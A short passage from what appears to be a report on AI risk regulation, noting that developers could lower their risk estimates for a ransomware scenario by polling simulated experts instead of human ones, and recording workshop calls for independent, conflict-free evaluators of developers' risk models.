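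Developers could easily get around such a limit at present. If a regulator capped the expected damage from the ransomware scenario at $1 billion a year, the cap would fall inside the 90% range, and a developer could lower its estimate considerably by asking simulated experts instead of human ones. Workshop participants wanted independent evaluators to check developers' risk models, and thought that no organization should audit a developer it also sells services to.
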